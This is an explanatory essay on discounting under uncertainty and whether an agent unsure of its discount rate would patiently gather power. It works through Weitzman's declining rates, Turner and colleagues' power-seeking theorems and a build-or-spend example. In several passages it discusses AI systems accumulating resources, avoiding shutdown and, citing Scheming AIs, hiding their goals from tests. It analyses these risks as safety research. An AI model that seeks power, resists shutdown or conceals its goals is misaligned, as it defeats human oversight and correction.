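# Will an agent that is unsure of its own discount rate gather power patiently?

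## Discounting, power, and an agent unsure how far ahead to look

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Economists discount when they compare the cost of cutting emissions today with benefits a century away, and computer scientists do so when they train software to make long sequences of decisions. In both fields, a single number usually sets how fast the weight falls. That number strongly affects whether an agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a program) takes whatever it can get at once or spends a long time preparing first.

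An agent may also be unsure of its discount rate, with several possible values and a probability for each. Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they asked how to weigh the distant future without knowing which interest rate will prevail. They found that the further ahead one looks, the closer the rate one should use gets to the lowest possible rate. Applied to artificial intelligence, the result suggests that a system unsure of its own patience might act as if it were very patient. Such a system might do best by first building up resources and influence, and by keeping people from switching it off.

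AI safety researchers already discuss how far ahead an AI system's goals reach. *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a system might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It lists goals that extend past the end of a training episode (one run of the task from start to finish) among the requirements for such behaviour.

### How discounting works

A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives after t steps is worth γ^t now. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 12% of its value, and a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003%. With γ = 0.999, the same two rewards keep about 98% and 90%.

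The same preference can be expressed as a discount rate, r = −ln γ, which works like an interest rate in reverse. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 0.105 per step, and a factor of 0.999 to a rate of about 0.001. A high factor and a low rate both mean patience, which can be confusing because computer scientists often call γ itself the discount rate. Here the term has the economists' meaning, r.

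The sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999, so small changes in γ near 1 make a large difference. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) call this sum the effective horizon in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. Their experiments use ten discount factors. Across the first nine, the horizon roughly doubles each time, from 2 steps at γ = 0.5 to 512 steps at about γ = 0.998. The tenth is γ = 1, where the horizon has no limit.

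"Horizon" is a slightly misleading word, since rewards beyond the effective horizon still hold a little over a third of the total weight at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers a half-life, the number of steps after which half of the total weight is used up. It is ln 2 / r, or about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Confusingly, Hutter calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon".

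One reason to discount is that an agent with no fixed end to its life may otherwise have nothing sensible to maximise, because one unit per step forever and two units per step forever both add up to infinity. Hutter gives a neater example, in which an agent can cash in only once and receives (k−1)/k if it does so at step k. The reward is zero at the first step, a half at the second, and approaches 1 as the agent waits longer. An agent with a known lifespan does best to wait until its last step. As the lifespan grows without limit, the best plan becomes to wait forever, which earns nothing.

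Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) lists other justifications for a constant discount factor γ. A constant factor models a fixed interest rate, keeps the mathematics simple, and fits an agent that has a probability of 1−γ of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. In that last case, γ is the chance of surviving one more step, and the effective horizon is the average number of steps the agent gets to act. An agent with γ = 0.999 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying at each step and can expect to act for about a thousand steps.

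### Policies, credences and power

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens and serves as a formal stand-in for the agent's goal.

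A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a decision-making strategy. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is largely the search for policies that earn a lot of reward over the long term. An optimal policy earns the most possible for a given reward function and discount factor. Changing the discount factor may therefore change the optimal policy, even if the goal and the world stay the same.

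An agent is unsure of its discount factor, in the sense used here, if it assigns probabilities to more than one possible value, whether or not it feels doubt. Each possible value is a candidate, and the probability the agent gives it is the agent's credence in that candidate. Credences add up to one.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is broader than the domination the word suggests in ordinary speech. The paper's formal measure averages over many reward functions. Money confers power in this sense because it helps with most things a person might want, and a person under physical restraint has little power because almost every goal becomes harder. An action seeks power if it leads to states from which the agent could do more across a wide range of possible goals. By this definition,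 both a student learning to read and a general planning a coup seek power.

Turner and colleagues retell a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. It does this only because more computing power helps with the proof. Sceptics cited in their paper reply that such stories project human drives onto machines that need not have them. Turner and colleagues therefore studied optimal policies mathematically, which takes human psychology out of the dispute but leaves open how closely any real system resembles an optimal policy.

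### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting an unsure agent to gather power runs as follows.

1. The agent is unsure of its discount factor. It has several candidates and a credence in each.
2. It handles the uncertainty by averaging. The weight it puts on a reward t steps away is the average of the candidates' weights, with each candidate counting in proportion to its credence.
3. The most patient candidate rules the far future, because by then the weights of all the others have dwindled to almost nothing.
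4. So the agent behaves like a patient one, and a patient agent gathers power.

The parts of this argument come from different literatures and were not designed to fit together. In reinforcement learning, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that does not know the risk, per step, that its run will end. Each possible risk corresponds to a discount factor, and averaging over these factors yields a discount function that no single factor can reproduce. The claim about the far future comes from Weitzman (1998), who was thinking about projects such as slowing global warming when he wrote *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. He also concluded that uncertainty should tilt today's policy towards what would be best if the low rate were the true one, which resembles the last step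 of the argument.

The link from patience to power rests mainly on work by Turner and colleagues. They prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Their most widely applicable results concern average-optimal policies, which maximise long-run average reward and so correspond to complete patience (γ = 1). For agents that are very patient but not completely so, they conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Impatient agents are not necessarily harmless either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses the same mathematical framework, notes that greedier optimal policies may accumulate short-term power, while the most far-sighted ones accumulate long-term power. What counts as seeking power in a given state therefore depends on the discount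 factor.

The argument seems weakest at the word "so" in its last step. The patient candidate dominates how the agent compares one distant reward with another, but most decisions about gathering power involve giving up reward now to get more later. An agent might be extremely patient when choosing between rewards at step 5,000 and step 5,100 and still decline to give up anything today. Whether it declines depends on the numbers, so a worked case helps.

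### Build or spend

An agent can either spend or build. If it spends, it gets 1 unit of reward at every step forever, starting now. If it builds, it gets nothing for 20 steps and 2 units at every step after that. The state records how many building steps the agent has completed, and a half-finished build gives no extra reward. The environment is deterministic and has no dangers. The agent knows all of this but not its discount factor, which it thinks is either 0.9 or 0.999. In the simplest case, it gives each value equal credence.

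Building is a very simple model of gathering power. It captures the timing, a period of sacrifice followed by a permanently larger income, but leaves out everything that would make such a plan alarming, such as other people from whom the extra income might come. It also involves only one reward function, whereas Turner and colleagues define power over many. But if a patient agent had no reason to build even here, where the investment is safe and permanently doubles its income, it would be hard to see why it would seize resources where it would meet resistance.

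With a single discount factor γ, spending is worth 1/(1−γ). Building is worth 2γ^20/(1−γ), because the stream is twice as large but starts 20 steps late. Building is therefore better exactly when 2γ^20 > 1, or when γ is greater than 2^(−1/20), about 0.966. In Hutter's terms, the agent should build when its half-life is longer than the building time, because the delay then discounts the doubled income by less than half.

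| Discount factor | Discount rate | Effective horizon | Weight on a reward 20 steps away | Total from spending | Total from building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 10 steps | 0.12 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.966 (threshold) | 0.035 | 29 steps | 0.50 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,960 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, spending is worth about four times as much as building, but with 0.999, building is worth nearly twice as much as spending. These figures assume that building takes 20 steps. With the same doubling of income, the better choice differs between the two discount factors for any building time from 7 to 692 steps. Under both factors, building is better if it takes less time than that, and spending is better if building takes more.

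Reversals of this kind are common even in very small problems. In one that Samiei and colleagues use, an agent at a fork can take 10 points at once or travel on to a jackpot of 200, which is discounted over four steps. They say the agent switches to the jackpot at γ = 0.5, but by the values they tabulate the switch comes slightly earlier, near 0.47. In their other fork, one branch pays 10 at once, and the other pays nothing, then 50, then takes 50 away. The longer branch is better only for discount factors between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent does not wait for the 50, and a very patient one gives the later loss almost the same weight as the gain. So greater patience does not always favour the delayed reward. It does in build-or-spend, because the sacrifice comes entirely first and the gain lasts forever, so that example is a favourable one for the argument.

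It is harder to say what an agent with credence in both candidates should do. The answer depends partly on what the agent is unsure about, since doubt over its own preferences and doubt over its chance of surviving call for different treatment. It also depends on the average at 20 steps, where this choice lies, as well as in the far future. Scale matters too, because the table's total of 1,000 will dominate its total of 10 in almost any average unless something brings them to a common measure. Two further questions are whether an agent that starts building keeps building as the steps go by, and whether theorems about completely patient agents apply to this one. A risk of shutdown, a declining benefit from extra reward or a goal with a natural end could each remove the reason to build. The last question, how far ahead present AI systems look, is a factual one.

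## Working out what the agent is unsure about

An unknown discount rate can mean that an agent doesn't know what return its investments will earn, how likely it is to survive each step, whether its goal ends with the present task, or how strongly it prefers sooner to later. These doubts are easy to confuse because their formulas can look alike. *Hyperbolic discounting is rational*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from a paper by Farmer and Geanakoplos and summarises the paper as showing that hyperbolic discounting is right when future discount rates are uncertain. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), for some positive k, so the weight falls quickly at first and slowly later on. Whether that is right for a particular agent depends on what its discount rate measures and what the agent can find out about it.

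### An unknown return on investment

An economist who discounts a benefit a century away often wants to know how much money, invested today, would grow to the same amount by then. The discount rate in this sense is a rate of return, which depends on markets and technology and is the same for patient and impatient investors. Bond prices and records of past returns are evidence about it, and anyone who waits long enough finds out what it was.

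Suppose that in build-or-spend the agent does not know whether a finished building will yield 1.5 or 2.5 units per step, and thinks the two equally likely. The agent may still be sure of its own goal, so this uncertainty is about the world. If it cares only about expected reward, it can treat the yield as 2 and choose as before, using its existing discount factor.

Uncertainty about compounding returns is trickier. One unit invested for 100 steps grows to about 2.7 units at 1% per step and about 132 units at 5%. The higher return dominates the average of those two amounts, but the lower return dominates the average of the two discount factors, and economists have argued over which average to use. An agent that wants as much as possible at step 100 should average the amounts. The chance of high returns then gives it a reason to invest that doesn't depend on any hidden patience in its goal.

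### An unknown chance of surviving

A reward may also lose value with delay because something may prevent the agent from collecting it. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this idea to explain why people in experiments discount the near future more steeply than a constant rate allows. A known constant hazard λ gives ordinary discounting, since the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). If the hazard is constant but unknown, the agent averages the survival chances, weighting each by its credence in that hazard. Sozou showed that when the credences fall off exponentially as the hazard rises, with mean hazard k, this average is exactly 1/(1+kt).

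An agent that is unsure of the hazard gives much more weight to distant rewards. With a known hazard of 0.05 per step, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.37 and a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.007. If the agent is unsure of the hazard, and its credences follow Sozou's pattern with a mean of 0.05, the weights are 0.5 and 0.17.

Averaging discount factors is the correct model here, because each candidate describes a way the world might be and the average gives the expected reward. Fedus and colleagues formalize this with a decision process in which a hazard is drawn at random at the start of each run and then stays fixed. Every policy has the same value in that process as in a version without hazards where the agent applies the averaged discount function D(t). The candidates are also already on the same scale, because a unit of reward is worth the same whichever hazard is real.

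Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show where the weights come from. The individuals in their model have no preference for sooner over later, but in each period they face a chance m of dying and a chance M that humanity goes extinct. Their expected happiness is the undiscounted total in each possible lifetime, averaged over lifetimes. Happiness at date t counts in every lifetime that reaches t, so its weight is the probability of getting that far, (1−m)^t(1−M)^t. The two risks together therefore act as a single discount factor of (1−m)(1−M) per period.

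If the same people care about a family line in which births replace deaths, their discount rate depends only on M, the risk of extinction. With a 2% yearly risk of death and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the effective horizon is about 48 years for the individual and 1,000 years for the line. So even an agent that knows every hazard exactly cannot work out its discount factor until it knows whether its goal depends on its own survival.

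This doubt is unusual because staying alive is itself evidence about the discount rate. Suppose the two candidates from build-or-spend, 0.9 and 0.999, are chances of surviving one more step, and the agent starts with equal credence in each. If it is still running after 10 steps, it should have lowered its credence in 0.9 to about 26%. That falls to 11% after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers a broader family of beliefs about the hazard, called Gamma distributions, for which the expected hazard after surviving t steps is α/(β+t). One can read α and β as a record of α failures in β steps of experience. An agent with a record of one failure in 20 steps expects a hazard of 0.05, and half that after another 20 steps without a failure.

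A declining discount rate need not make the agent change its mind. Collins, in *Evolution and irrationality*, discusses someone who has agreed to wait 31 days for two bottles of wine instead of taking a smaller reward sooner. Under Sozou's model, that person would not switch on day 30, because by then they have 30 days of evidence about the hazard, so the model can't account for people who do switch at the last moment. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that an agent who updates on its survival can stick to its plans whatever the pattern of risk, provided that its underlying time preference is constant. He also points out that human mortality rises with age after childhood, so a person's expected hazard falls only if what they learn about their own frailty outweighs the effect of ageing.

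In Fedus and colleagues' model, the hazard does not depend on the state or the agent's actions. But an agent that can make itself harder to switch off can lower the hazard, and no fixed D(t) can represent that choice.

### A goal with an unknown end

An agent may know that it cares equally about every step while its goal lasts, but not know when the goal stops applying. For AI systems, the question is usually whether a system trained on short tasks cares about anything after the task. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that people often confuse. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized" episode is the stretch of time over which training directly pushes a system to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this stretch cannot exceed six months, because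 no update to the system reflects anything that happens later, and it may be far shorter. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the incentivized episode.

Training can leave open how far into the future an agent's goal extends. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A system that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes may earn the same reward as one that wants as many as possible over all time. Which goal training produces then depends on something other than reward, perhaps on which goal is simpler to represent. Such a system could know everything about its training and still be unsure whether it cares about coins after the ten minutes.

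Uncertainty about a deadline gives a mixture too. Let T be the last step at which the goal applies. If the agent knew T, it would add up its rewards from step 0 to step T without discounting. If it is unsure of T, it averages these sums, weighted by the probability of each T. The reward at step t counts whenever T is at least t, so its weight is D(t) = P(T ≥ t), the probability that the goal still applies at t. A constant discount factor γ is the special case in which the goal has a probability of 1−γ of ending after each step.

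However, averaging over deadlines can give a different result from averaging over discount factors. Averaging constant discount factors always gives a rate that falls with distance or stays level. But if the deadline is equally likely to be any step from 1 to 100, each further step of delay removes 1% of the remaining weight near the start, 2% around step 50 and 9% around step 90. The agent becomes less patient the further ahead it looks. No credences over constant discount factors can reproduce this, so here the agent should average over deadlines instead.

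The result changes if the agent thinks its goal might have no end. Suppose the agent in build-or-spend is 90% sure its goal ends after step 10 and gives a 10% chance to the goal continuing forever with γ = 0.999. If the goal ends, spending yields 11 units and building yields nothing. If it continues, spending is worth 1,000 and building 1,960. On average, building is worth 196 and spending about 110, so the agent builds even though it thinks its goal will probably end before building yields anything. A chance of a little over 1% that the goal never ends is enough to make building better on average.

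That calculation assumes that a unit of reward now is worth the same whether the goal is short or long. The assumption is sound if the agent is unsure when people will call off the task, since a coin collected now is worth the same whenever that happens, but it is much less reliable if the agent is unsure which of two goals it has.

An agent that is unsure of the schedule can read the instructions or ask, but one that is unsure how far its own goal extends needs a situation in which the short and long versions of that goal would lead to different actions. *Scheming AIs* describes such a test, run by Krueger and colleagues. Each day a simple agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. If a day counts as an episode, only an agent that cares about later episodes has a reason to give. Policy gradients, a common training method, produced agents that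 took the 1 unit. Q-learning, another method, sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time, even though it ignores reward from later episodes.

These results concern what a training process encourages, and a more capable system may end up with a different goal. Developers might also reward a system immediately for actions they expect to raise a company's long-run profit, and the system might come to pursue long-run profit itself. The length of the training episode is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the system's goal extends.

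### An unknown preference

On the most literal reading of the question, the agent does not know how much less it cares about a reward simply because it comes later. This is a fact about the agent's goal, and learning about the outside world gives the agent no direct evidence about it. If the agent starts with 50% credence in each of two possible preferences, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.999, that should not change after it survives 50 steps.

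Evidence about the agent's discount rate has to come from the source of its goal, which could be a written specification, its builders' intentions, or settled habits of choice. As *Scheming AIs* stresses, reinforcement learning makes actions that led to reward more likely and leaves open what objectives the system acquires, if any. A discount factor of 0.99 in the training code sets how the algorithm weights delayed rewards, but the trained system may weight them differently or have no such weighting.

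The case for averaging is also weaker here. An agent that is unsure of its survival averages because it wants the highest expected reward, and the reward is the same under every candidate survival rate. Candidate preferences, however, assign different values to a future that the agent may be able to predict perfectly. To add up their totals when choosing whether to build or spend, the agent needs an exchange rate between the two sets of values, and no observation will supply one. It could instead act on the preference it thinks most likely, or put off large decisions while it looks for better evidence. Averaging is one reasonable compromise, but it needs a separate justification.

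It also has a drawback that doubt about survival avoids. Halevy notes, following the economist Omar Azfar, that an agent with an unknown constant discount rate makes inconsistent choices over time, because the passage of time does not change its credences about that rate.

### What behaviour can reveal about patience

If an agent's specification doesn't state its discount factor, the agent might try to infer it from its own behavior. But Halevy shows that an observer can detect only the sum of the agent's rate of pure time preference and its current hazard. An agent that discounts at 0.1 per step might be completely patient and face a hazard of 0.1, or it might be impatient and face no hazard. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) similarly point out that doubt about whether a promised payoff will arrive adds to any preference for having it sooner, and that the combined discount rate falls with waiting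 time even if the preference is constant.

An experimenter can separate a dislike of waiting from doubt that a reward will arrive by measuring one of them directly. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's explanation into two claims, either of which could be false without the other. One is that people's estimate of the chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The other is that they value the reward at that chance times its size, with no separate dislike of waiting. Asking people how likely they think a delayed reward is to arrive tests the first claim, and comparing their answers with their choices tests the second. An agent could run a similar check on itself by considering rewards that are certain to arrive, since any discounting that remains is preference.

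Fitting a discount parameter to an agent's behaviour is not enough to show what the agent is unsure about. *The anatomy of choice* observes that a fitted parameter cannot distinguish between prior beliefs that might lead to the same choices. It recommends comparing whole models of how the agent sees its situation.

A deeper obstacle is that a change in the reward function can offset a change in patience. In an appendix to their paper on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues prove (Proposition E.30) that for any reward function R and any two discount factors γ and γ* between 0 and 1, there is a reward function R′ that has exactly the same optimal policies at γ* as R has at γ.

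The construction works backwards from values. The value of a state, for an agent that acts optimally from there on, is the reward in that state plus γ times the expected value of the best next state. Turner and colleagues keep the list of values fixed, replace γ with γ*, and solve for the reward:

R′(s) = V(s) − γ* × max over actions of the expected V(s′)

Here V(s) is the optimal value of state s under R and γ, and s′ is the next state. Since every state has the same value as before, the agent ranks its possible next states in the same order, and the same actions remain optimal.

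Suppose the agent in build-or-spend chooses once, at the start. Such a reward function then attaches rewards to situations: spending, each of the 20 building steps, and the finished state.

| Situation | Reward for an agent with γ = 0.999 | Value of being there | Reward that makes an agent with γ = 0.9 choose the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Building, steps 1 to 20 | 0 | 1,960 rising to 1,998 | 194 rising to 198 |
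| Finished | 2 | 2,000 | 200 |

Both agents build. The patient one accepts 20 steps with no payoff to get the income that follows. For the impatient one, building is from the first step almost twice as rewarding as spending, so it would build even if it ignored the future. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell which agent was patient.

The proof depends on the environment's transition rule, which determines how actions lead from one state to another. The formula for R′ contains the expected value of the next state, which depends on that rule. If the rule stays the same, cancelling the reward and γ* from both sides of the optimality condition for R′ leaves the optimality condition for R. If the rule changes, the old R′ generally no longer leads to the same optimal behaviour as R. Suppose that building never finishes, and that after step 20 the agent goes back to step 1. The patient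 agent now expects nothing from building, so it spends. The impatient agent still receives nearly 200 units at every building step, so it keeps building.

An agent that does not know its reward function can learn nothing about its discount factor γ from its choices in a single environment, however many it observes. If it knows its reward function, it can learn a range for γ. Turner and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward function and a finite environment, the set of optimal policies changes only a limited number of times as γ moves from 0 to 1, so each observed policy fits one or more ranges of discount factors. With the original rewards of build-or-spend, an agent that builds knows only that its γ is at least 0.966.

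Observing the agent in several environments reveals much more, provided that its rewards stay the same across them. If the agent faces build-or-spend with different building times, the longest building time it accepts narrows γ to a small range. An agent that accepts 692 steps and refuses 693 must have a γ within about two millionths of 0.999.

The agent may still be unsure whether it enjoys building for its own sake, but varying the payoff helps it find out. An agent that is only just willing to build for 20 steps to double its income might have γ = 0.966 and get nothing from building itself, or it might have γ = 0.887 and get 0.9 units from each building step. If building tripled its income instead, it would build for up to 31 steps in the first case and up to 25 in the second. Two kinds of variation were enough here because only two numbers were unknown. A reward function with many unknown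 parts would need many more.

An outside observer using these methods has to contend with concealment. According to *Scheming AIs*, a system that cares only about the current episode will generally reveal its goal in a test even when doing so reduces its reward, while one that cares about what comes later may have a reason to hide it. An agent examining its own record has no such reason, but the record can still mislead it. If the agent made its past choices by averaging over candidate discount rates, those choices reflect the averaging, and it would be circular to treat them as evidence of a patient goal.

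## Averaging the discount rates

Someone unsure of the right discount rate could average the possible rates and discount at the result, or work out what a future reward is worth under each rate and average those values. The two methods can give very different answers. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, consider $1,000 due in 200 years when the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At the average rate of 4%, the money is worth 34 cents today. The average of its values at 1% and 7% is $68, about 200 times as much. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% case, because the money is worth $135 at 1% and less than a tenth of a cent at 7%.

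Weitzman argues for averaging the values, because an investor who must commit before learning the rate can expect exactly that average. He requires that the project be small compared with the world economy and that its payoff not depend on which rate turns out to be the true one. The first condition would fail for an agent whose plans were large enough to change the economy.

### Why the averaged rate falls

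Suppose an agent has candidates γ₁ to γₙ, with credences p₁ to pₙ. Its averaged discount function is

D(t) = p₁γ₁^t + p₂γ₂^t + … + pₙγₙ^t

The formula assumes that a unit of reward now counts the same under every candidate discount rate, so D(0) = 1. This convention, the date-0 scale, fits uncertainty about survival better than uncertainty about preferences.

It helps to write each candidate as a rate, with γᵢ = e^(−rᵢ). The rate that D(t) implies at distance t is the proportion by which it is shrinking there, R(t) = −D′(t)/D(t). Differentiating the sum gives

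R(t) = w₁(t)r₁ + … + wₙ(t)rₙ, where wᵢ(t) = pᵢγᵢ^t / D(t)

Here wᵢ(t) is candidate i's share of the averaged weight at distance t. At t = 0 the shares equal the credences, so the agent starts with the ordinary average of its candidate rates. Further out, the shares change. If candidate 1 is the most patient, the ratio of any other candidate's share to candidate 1's is (pⱼ/p₁) × e^(−(rⱼ−r₁)t). Since rⱼ is greater than r₁, this ratio shrinks towards zero, however small p₁ is, as long as it is not zero. Candidate 1's share therefore approaches one, and R(t) approaches r₁, the lowest rate. (Christian Gollier, who averaged future values instead of present ones, arrived at the highest rate.)

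Weitzman also shows that the rate never rises on the way down. Its slope is

R′(t) = −Σ wᵢ(t) × (rᵢ − R(t))²

which is minus the variance of the candidate rates, with each candidate counting in proportion to its share. The rate falls fastest where the shares are evenly split between very different rates, and it levels off once one candidate holds nearly all the weight.

Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, in *Declining Discount Rates*, give figures for an even chance of 1% or 7%. The constant rate that would give the right present value for a benefit is 3.96% if the benefit is one year away, 1.69% at 100 years and 1.17% at 400 years. These are averages over the whole wait. The rate from one year to the next, R(t), falls faster and is already about 1.01% by year 100. Government schedules usually state this year-to-year rate, known as the forward rate, so they can seem to discount the future less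 than they do.

Weitzman's model lets the interest rate change over time within each scenario, starting near today's rate and eventually settling at that scenario's long-run level. In one of the futures he imagines, an unforeseen technology brings rapid, clean growth. In another, people suffer from crowding and pollution and are disappointed with their progress. The averaged rate approaches the lowest of the long-run levels.

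He adds a thought experiment that limits how much this matters for decisions today. Suppose everyone knows the rate for the first T years and nobody knows it afterwards. The averaged rate then stays level until T and only then begins to fall. If the known rate is 4% and T is 50 years, a benefit in year 50 keeps about 13.5% of its value, and no later benefit can keep more, however low the later rates are. The economist David Pannell makes the same point in *Weitzman discounting*, a post on his blog Pannell Discussions. Even if the rate between years 99 and 100 were zero, a benefit in year 100 would still be discounted for all the earlier years. Pannell thinks the effect matters mainly for costs and benefits more than 50 to 100 years away.

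### A one-in-a-hundred candidate

The candidate discount rates from build-or-spend show how soon the patient one can dominate the average. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in 0.9 and 1% in 0.999.

| Steps away | Weight from 0.9 | Weight from 0.999 | D(t) | Share of 0.999 | Factor for one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1% | 0.901 |
| 20 | 0.1204 | 0.0098 | 0.1302 | 8% | 0.907 |
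| 44 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0.0192 | 50% | 0.949 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 | 99.7% | 0.999 |

The last column gives D(t+1)/D(t), the factor by which the agent discounts one further step of delay. Near the present, the agent is almost as impatient as if it were sure of 0.9. The two candidates contribute equally at step 44, where the averaged rate also falls fastest. By step 100, the agent compares distant rewards almost exactly as an agent sure of 0.999 would.

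Lowering the credence in 0.999 delays the crossover surprisingly little. The crossover comes at ln(pⱼ/p₁)/(rⱼ−r₁) steps, so each tenfold cut in that credence adds only about 22 steps. With a credence of one in a million, the crossover comes at step 132. If the agent also has a one-in-a-million credence in 0.99999, that candidate outweighs 0.999 from about step 9,300. How the agent discounts the far future therefore depends on the most patient candidate it has not ruled out completely, and agents that agree on all the likely candidates may still disagree about which one that is.

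However, D(t) is already small by the time the patient candidate accounts for most of it. At step 100, a reward is worth less than 1% of the same reward now. At step 20, when the finished build first gives a reward, D(t) is 0.130, compared with 0.122 for an agent that is sure of 0.9. If the build gave a reward only at step 20, the 1% credence would hardly affect its value.

But building yields reward forever, so the choice depends on the sum of the weights. That sum is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9, and about half of it comes from the candidate with 1% credence. Spending is worth 19.9 and building 22.0, so the agent narrowly prefers to build, even though it is 99% sure of a discount factor under which spending is worth four times as much.

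### Candidates that are not exponential

The argument so far uses candidates with constant rates. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, state Weitzman's result for a much wider class. Each candidate can have any smooth, falling discount function Dᵢ(t), whose rate at distance t is rᵢ(t) = −Dᵢ′(t)/Dᵢ(t). If each of these rates approaches a limit as t grows, the rate of the averaged function approaches the lowest of these limits.

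The candidate with the lowest discount rate in the limit dominates the average in the far future, even if another candidate is more patient for a long time first. Suppose one candidate discounts at 0.001 per step for 500 steps and at 0.2 from then on, and another discounts at 0.105 throughout. With equal credences, the first dominates until about step 1,050, and the second dominates after that. Weitzman expects something similar when low interest rates can last a very long time but not forever. His conclusion would then hold for the coming centuries but fail for the remotest millennia.

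The theorem is uninformative if every candidate is hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1+ht) at time t. The rate of such a candidate is h/(1+ht), which tends to zero for every h, so no candidate has a lower limit than the others. Anchugina and colleagues therefore compare the averaged function D(t) with hyperbolas instead of exponentials. They define h(t) by D(t) = 1/(1+h(t)t) and prove that it falls steadily towards the weighted harmonic mean of the candidates' values of h, which is 1 divided by the weighted average of 1/hᵢ. For candidates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 with equal credences, that limit is about 0.0164, below the ordinary average of 0.02.

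Averaging supports patience much less strongly when the candidates are hyperbolic than when they are exponential. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in h = 0.1 and 1% credence in h = 0.001. The average of 1/h is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9, so h(t) tends to about 0.05, which is half the impatient value and fifty times the patient one. At long range, each candidate's share of the average discount factor settles at about 50%, whereas with exponential candidates the impatient one's share would shrink toward zero. If all the candidates are hyperbolic, the most patient one never determines the average alone, however distant the reward.

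Averaging still makes such an agent more patient at long range than its candidates might suggest. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three authors, studies "decreasing impatience", meaning that the same extra delay matters less the further away it lies. If two different discount functions have this property to the same degree, their average has it to a greater degree.

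### Spreading credence over a range

An agent need not have a short list of candidates. It might think that any discount factor between 0 and 1 is as likely as any other. The average is then an integral, and it has a simple answer:

D(t) = ∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1+t)

This is a hyperbola with k = 1. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows slowly, reaching about 5.2 after 100 steps and 14.4 after a million, but it eventually exceeds any number. One reason for discounting was to avoid infinite totals. Every candidate below 1 does this, but the average over the candidates does not.

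In build-or-spend both plans now have an infinite total, so comparing totals no longer settles the choice, but we can still compare running totals. Spending leads until step 748, when building overtakes it permanently. If building took 1,000 steps instead of 20, it would overtake spending after about 1.8 million steps. A permanent doubling of income eventually makes up for any length of preparation, so an agent that preferred the plan whose running total eventually leads would accept any finite sacrifice to get that doubling.

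Ruling out the most extreme candidates makes the totals finite, but the agent's choice then depends on the cutoff. If it spreads its credence evenly between 0 and 0.999, spending is worth 6.9 and building 6.7, so it spends. If the upper end is 0.9999, spending is worth 9.2 and building 11.2, so it builds. The added candidates, those between 0.999 and 0.9999, have less than a tenth of 1% of the agent's credence.

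In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists what discount rate they would use and turned their answers into a continuous probability distribution. According to Newell and Pizer, he asked for their "professionally considered gut feeling" about environmental projects. Each economist named a constant rate, but the spread of opinion made the effective rate decline substantially over time.

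The gamma distribution of the title is the family used earlier for beliefs about an unknown hazard. With parameters α and β, its mean is α/β, and averaging over it gives

D(t) = (β/(β+t))^α, with the same falling rate as before, R(t) = α/(β+t)

When α = 1, the averaged discount function is the ordinary hyperbola that Sozou derived. Other values of α give a hyperbola raised to a power. The even spread over discount factors is the special case α = β = 1. The total weight is β/(α−1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

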